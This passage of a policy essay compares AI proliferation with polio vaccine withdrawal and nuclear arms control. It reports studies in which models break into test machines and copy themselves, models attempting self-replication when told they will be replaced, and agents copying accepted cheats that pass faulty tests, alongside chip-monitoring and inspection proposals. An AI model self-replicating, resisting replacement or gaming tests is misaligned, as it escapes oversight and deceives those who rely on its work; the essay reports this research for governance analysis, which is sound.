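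The withdrawal went wrong partly because viruses descended from the oral polio vaccine were still circulating after it was withdrawn, and partly because countries lost the immunity that had kept those viruses in check. Molodecky and Sutter advise against withdrawing types 1 and 3 of the vaccine until health agencies have ended every persistent outbreak and built up immunity and vaccine stocks. They also suggest withdrawing it region by region, starting with the safest, and agreeing in advance on what would count as failure.

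#### The redesigned vaccine

Scientists have since built a more stable type 2 polio vaccine, called nOPV2. They altered the section of genetic code that weakens the virus, so that it needs several mutations to regain its strength, whereas a single mutation used to restore much of it. They also moved a section that the virus needs in order to multiply, which makes it harder for the virus to swap its weakened part for a dangerous one from a related virus. They also changed the enzyme that copies the genetic code so that it makes fewer errors.

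The World Health Organization allowed emergency use of the new vaccine in November 2020, and countries began using it in March 2021. Early estimates suggest that it is roughly 80% less likely to start an outbreak than the old type 2 vaccine, though it has still started some. Molodecky and Sutter found that waiting for the new vaccine had delayed several campaigns that could have used the old one. Even so, reducing a product's ability to produce dangerous descendants is more promising than trying to catch them all afterwards.

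### AI models that copy themselves

The closest AI equivalent of a live virus would be a model that copies its weights to another computer, starts running there, and repeats the process. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that cover the main steps: getting money and computing power, stealing weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running. None of the five models it tested was a credible threat. They could rent computers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks or keep copies running for long.

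UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and UK AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors where possible. Outside the tests, a model would also have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing, which is much harder than passing separate tests.

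*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole copying process, but on a machine the model could already use. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added the break-in. The researchers told models to enter a deliberately weak test machine and set up a working copy there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the results were:

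| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model | 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open-weight model instead. Qwen copied itself, and in one demonstration it spread to three more machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next.

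The reproduction number helps to show what these percentages mean. If a copy attacks n suitable machines before someone shuts it down, and each attack succeeds with probability p, then

R = n × p

At a 33% success rate, a copy needs to try four machines to push R above 1, compared with 17 at a 6% rate. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so R would exceed 1 even if only one in 200 succeeded.

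But that calculation assumes a steady supply of suitable machines. The test machines each had one easy flaw and no defences, and the model had their locations. Few computers on the internet have chips powerful enough to run such a model, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also attract attention.

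#### Smaller models on cheap devices

In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models could be months away from copying themselves across low-powered devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They expected slow growth, with the number of copies doubling over days, but no central point at which anyone could stop it. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow about a thousandfold in a month, as long as the models kept finding vulnerable devices.

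The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes the tests. The researchers split a model across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in 43 minutes. In a separate test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices had an entry point that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

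Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that this showed no self-replication and no hacking. He is right that no model copied itself from one small device to the next, but the tests do show that several of the necessary steps work. The forecast of "months" depends on small models catching up with GLM-5.2, which Zhou and Freeman expected to happen by the end of 2026 if past trends continued.

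Something also has to lead a model to copy itself. Air and colleagues write that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although other researchers have provoked attempts, for example by telling a model that its developer was about to replace it. A criminal could instruct an open-weight model to spread. Despite the rising scores, Anthropic and OpenAI have removed self-replication from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards under their safety policies.

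#### Copies that do not evolve

Unlike a virus, a model's weight file is copied exactly, so natural selection has no mutations to work on (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*). This difference is important because poliovirus became dangerous again through errors in copying.

Hintze also tested models that reproduce by training their offspring, which does introduce errors. Very small ones evolved, but most mutations in the simplest version broke the program. Reproducing a large model this way is still too expensive and technically infeasible. Exact copies share weaknesses and should be easier to recognize than a changing virus. They are not entirely predictable, though, because a model can try a different approach on each computer without changing its weights.

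### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behavior can spread through a group of AI agents even if no weights move. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

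When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents had cheated before there was a cheat to copy, mainly because one sentence in the team instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the tests.

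Rejecting cheats had a limited effect because other agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by about 40% per round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbors, and cheating may have been easier on some problems, which would also raise the rate among neighbors. The experiments in which Vaid planted a cheat in the record are therefore better evidence of cause and effect.

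Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds.

Unlike polio, the cheating mostly stopped once the shared record was gone. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules on a second problem. The cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. A new agent given only the first agent's notes was hardly affected.

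About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with an unfair test, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Some models evidently resist this influence much better than others, and a group of mixed models might have a lower R.

### Where the epidemic comparison fits

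| What spreads | What produces the next case | Does R describe it well? | What would lower R or stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that people copy | Someone who wants the model | Usually not | Withholding the weights |
| Weights that a model copies | The previous copy | Yes, if copies can find new computers | Repairing vulnerable computers and shutting down copies sooner |
| Behavior among agents | An agent's work that others can see | Fairly well, within one group | Early warnings and better checks before acceptance |

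Most people who copy an AI model download it from the same few websites, such as Hugging Face, so earlier downloads do not cause later ones. Making each holder less likely to share a copy therefore achieves little while a public source remains.

The history of the oral polio vaccine is still relevant to open-weight models, because models made from them by fine-tuning or distillation survive when the original disappears. Scientists reduced the danger of one such vaccine, nOPV2, before release by altering the weakened virus so that it was less likely to become harmful again. AI developers can try something similar by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that there are fewer harmful abilities for someone to recover later. UK AISI sees early evidence that this filtering works, but does not yet know how precisely it can remove harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

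Governments could also repeat the mistake of the 2016 polio vaccine withdrawal if they withdrew a hosted model that security teams use to find flaws while a similar open model remained in circulation. Polio experts now want high immunity before the next vaccine withdrawal. The equivalent for AI would be to repair the most important software before withdrawing the model.

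## Treaties and inspections between states

The polio vaccine withdrawal of 2016 required 155 countries and territories to act within two weeks, and they did, because none of them stood to gain by keeping the old vaccine. But a state can gain by secretly keeping a weapon, so agreements about weapons often come with inspections, which the inspected state may regard as spying.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

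When President Kennedy forecast 15 to 25 nuclear powers in 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists five more that have them today: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Political scientists count about 30 countries that have at least explored getting nuclear weapons, so most of them stopped before building any.

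Kennedy was pressing for a nuclear test ban at the time and was describing what might happen if negotiations failed. Governments then spent decades trying to prevent that outcome, so the forecast was not simply wrong.

Later nuclear weapons programmes struggled more than early ones. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years. Hymans mostly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists, though export controls presumably slowed the work too.

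Some countries could build a bomb and have not. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for over 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg each. In a study for the US Air Force, Kincade noted that the testing and deployment of nuclear weapons had slowed even as nuclear knowledge became easier to get. Kincade concluded that political decisions inside each country mattered at least as much as suppliers' controls.

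Japan is one of many countries able to build nuclear weapons that the United States has promised to defend. Such a promise gives a country less need for a bomb, and Washington can threaten to withdraw it. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and a contract to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at stake, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. But Britain and France built bombs while under American protection, and neutral Sweden gave up its programme without a formal guarantee from any country.

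Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. This record overstates the treaty's effect, because governments that did not want a bomb had the least reason to stay out. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each government was to join treaties of this kind. They still found that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

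The early Non-Proliferation Treaty can't have done much by force. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likens it to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes had not joined. Some of those countries later lost interest in the bomb. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their presumed programmes in 1991, after both moved from military to civilian rule (Scheinman 2021). By 1995 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had also given up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Kemp, whose work on centrifuges casts doubt on export controls, concludes that governments should rely less on restricting supply and more on influencing motives. Jenkins thinks that conclusion deserves a wide debate.

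In practice the causes worked together. American pressure on South Korea succeeded because the country depended on American troops and also needed a French factory. Lack of desire is the least promising of these causes for AI, since almost every government wants the most capable models it can get. An ally's support might still reduce demand, because a country with dependable access to American models has less reason to build its own. But in June 2026 the export order against Anthropic cut off users in allied countries overnight, which gave those countries reason to doubt that their access is dependable.

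### The Baruch Plan and the bargain that replaced it

In early 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not stop countries from building atomic bombs. A civilian plant could produce bomb material, and a few inspectors could not reliably stop the government that ran it from using that material for weapons. The group therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant. A country running such a plant itself would be in violation, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for.

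Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their atomic weapons first and work out controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreign inspectors roam its territory. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

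The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. Stalin had made the bomb a priority in August 1945, and the plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on it while the United States still had nuclear weapons. The side that is behind in AI would face the same choice if the side that is ahead proposed a freeze.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

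Each side has accused the other of breaking the bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reported that American officials were complaining that other states would not punish Iran and North Korea for violations. Many countries without nuclear weapons thought that those with them had never been serious about disarmament.

### The programme that inspectors missed

Under the original system, a government declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked the declaration. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre.

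The IAEA's board then confirmed that the agency could demand to see undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved a stronger, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can take swabs in more places and enter any building at a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol. Iran signed it but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

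### After inspectors find a breach

North Korea was an early case in which inspectors detected a false declaration but failed to stop a bomb. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, but the IAEA found from samples that it had done so several times. When the agency demanded to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect.

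In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has tested five more since, despite UN sanctions. The discovery delayed the first test by 14 years, mostly because it led to the 1994 deal.

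In 2002, an opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant. Sanctions and negotiations led to an agreement in 2015 that limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 anyway, and Iran started exceeding the limits the next year. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

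The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile as 440.9 kg, dated June 13, 2025. Iran had enriched the uranium to as much as 60%, so it could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026, it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

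A wider war between the United States and Iran began on February 28, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the war has also hit nuclear facilities, but The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on them since the 2025 campaign. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

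The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that the attacks caused the standoff, and that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would see the inspectors' findings and could use them to choose targets. This fear has some basis when the inspected state is at war with a board member, though the argument is also convenient for a government with something to hide.

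The dispute also kept the NPT's five-yearly review conference in New York from reaching agreement. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states worked for four weeks on an eight-page closing document. The American delegation insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. On May 22, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, gave up without putting the text forward.

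The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail to agree on a closing document, and Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Members' obligations do not depend on a closing document, and governments kept expressing support for the treaty throughout. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

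### Audits that airlines care about

Governments accept outside checks on aviation more readily, because a country that fails one can lose business. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews as long as these meet common minimum standards. If a country falls below them, others may turn its aircraft away. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited its members' aviation authorities, checking for instance whether they have adequate laws and enough trained inspectors.

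ICAO cannot fine anyone, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from countries with large markets. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA began assessing whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. If a country's authority does not, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines, sometimes including every airline from a country.

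| Country | Penalty | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | EU ban on all its airlines | July 2007 | In stages, by June 2018 |
| India | No new flights to the United States | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Thailand | No new flights to the United States | December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Mexico | No new flights to the United States | May 2021 | September 2023 |

All four governments eventually satisfied the auditors, though Thailand took more than nine years. None of them had a secret programme to protect, and safer airlines were in their own interest. The system works less well on the countries that dominate it. Most of the world had relied on the US regulator, the FAA, to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the EU on March 12, and the FAA on March 13.

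#### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this system to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organization that would set minimum standards for how governments regulate AI developers. It would audit each government's laws and enforcement but leave national regulators to license companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from countries the organization had not certified, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs needed to build AI. Military AI would be exempt because states are unlikely to open it to auditors.

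The threat to withhold chips is credible while so few companies make them, but an import ban would be much harder to enforce. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country registered it, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Someone can also download an open model from an uncertified country without importing any goods.

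The proposal would also be hard to enforce against the largest countries. If the United States or China failed an audit, few members could afford to stop trading with it. An audit that required binding rules would fail the United States today, since its review of frontier models is officially voluntary. For other countries, the proposal has an advantage over the NPT. A country that fell short would face a trade penalty that others could impose quickly and lift when it improved, so they wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and going to war.

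### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman's idea of "something like an IAEA" appeals more to people in AI than to people who study nuclear weapons. CIRSD names Gary Marcus and the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury as supporters alongside Altman, and says the critics are nuclear experts.

Supporters stress that the IAEA also helps its members. Many countries go to it for help with radiotherapy or nuclear power, as a speaker quoted by CyberScoop observes. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, suggests a similar exchange for AI. Countries that accepted controls on advanced chips, licensing of data centers and monitoring of who trains very capable models would get easier access to such models for peaceful use. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" uses the same idea, and O'Keefe told Lawfare that it adapts the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

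Hosted models would suit this exchange better than reactors did, because a developer can end access to a hosted model at once. Canada could not take back the reactor in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 test. Knowing that they could lose access, recipients may prefer an open model that nobody can switch off.

#### Whether there is anything to inspect

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that nuclear inspections give confidence that nobody is diverting material, but thinks the model fits AI poorly. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, also emphasise how different AI is from nuclear technology. One difference, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, is that AI has no ingredient like plutonium.

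Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control suggests that inspectors could count AI chips as they leave the few factories that make them, track them to data centers, and check that their owners use them only for permitted work. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks monitoring chips would be much easier than monitoring nuclear supplies, because chip production depends on two companies, TSMC and ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

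Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to show what a chip has been doing without revealing a company's secrets. Baker also recommends that governments start an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they agree to do so. Neither preparation was finished by late 2026.

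Inspectors would not need to visit every data center. Suppose a country declares 500, breaks the rules in k of them, and inspectors choose 50 at random each year. Each site has a 90% chance of escaping a visit, so the chance of visiting at least one guilty site is approximately

1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance of detecting a violation within a year is 10% if one site is cheating, 41% if five are, and 88% if twenty are. If a single site cheats for five years, the chance of catching it is also 41%. That could deter a government that expects a lasting penalty, but one that hopes to win a race within a year might take the risk.

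Random visits cannot find undeclared sites. A secret site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s would be hard to hide because it would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as about 10,000 American homes. But a site with 760 would need only about a megawatt, which a large office building can use, and better algorithms keep increasing what a site of that size could train. Even an honest count of chips would omit the hundreds of thousands already smuggled.

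Counting chips would also miss most of what happens after training. Inspectors at a data center would not notice someone copying the weights onto a disk or fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few machines elsewhere. Baker's study is about large-scale development, so these gaps limit the method but do not refute it.

#### Whether anyone would enforce the rules

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) urges people who want such an agency to consider the limitations of the IAEA model. Iran shows the most obvious one. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. Brundage infers that an AI agency may be necessary for some purposes but would not settle disputes between states whose interests conflict.

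North Korea's freeze and the 2015 agreement with Iran both delayed weapons while they lasted, and neither would have been possible without inspectors. An inspection agency can give governments reliable facts and a reason to negotiate, but the governments still have to decide what to do about a breach.

An AI agency might also take too long to set up. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, it opened in 1957, the NPT took effect in 1970, and stronger inspections came in 1997. Few AI capabilities stay scarce for even a year. Supporters could answer that the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, so those two governments could start before 190 countries agree.

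Starting with a few states might also produce stronger inspections. *who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from arms control history that treaties between two parties allowed the most inspection, while treaties with more members gave them more consultation and less access. On this view, a global AI agency might let most countries file complaints while a few states with the most computing power decided what counted as compliance. The Additional Protocol is a partial exception. More than 140 countries accept its inspections, but it binds only those that choose to join.

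Finally, inspections could make the inspected sites easier to attack. Iran fears that inspectors' findings will guide bombers, and a register of data centers could serve as a target list. The danger would be greater under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects. A register would add little risk for the largest data centers, which are already visible from space. A state would have more to lose by declaring small or military sites, which satellites are most likely to miss.

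### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun talks about AI but have not agreed to any inspections. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

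The United States and China have not even settled on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, and want the United States and China to make a habit of talking before they need to. Washington and Moscow did this in the Cold War by setting up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreeing in 1971 to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The 1971 agreement would be a useful model for defining an AI incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to speed up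 work on military crisis communications.

China and the United States can still agree on limiting nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a shared position that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop them. Two nuclear powers can more easily agree that a third country should not have nuclear weapons than agree to limit their own.

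Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American companies must stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had considered the decision or just pressed a button.

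Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a broader "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

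The announced measures would commit countries to overseeing their own developers, as aviation rules do with airlines, but would not send inspectors into one another's data centers. The announcement proposes no penalty for a country that ignores them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join. Britain has less domestic regulation to offer them as an example because it is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

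Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before then. The auditors that Trager and colleagues propose would need such standards, just as ICAO needed a written list of what a competent aviation authority does before it could fail Thailand.
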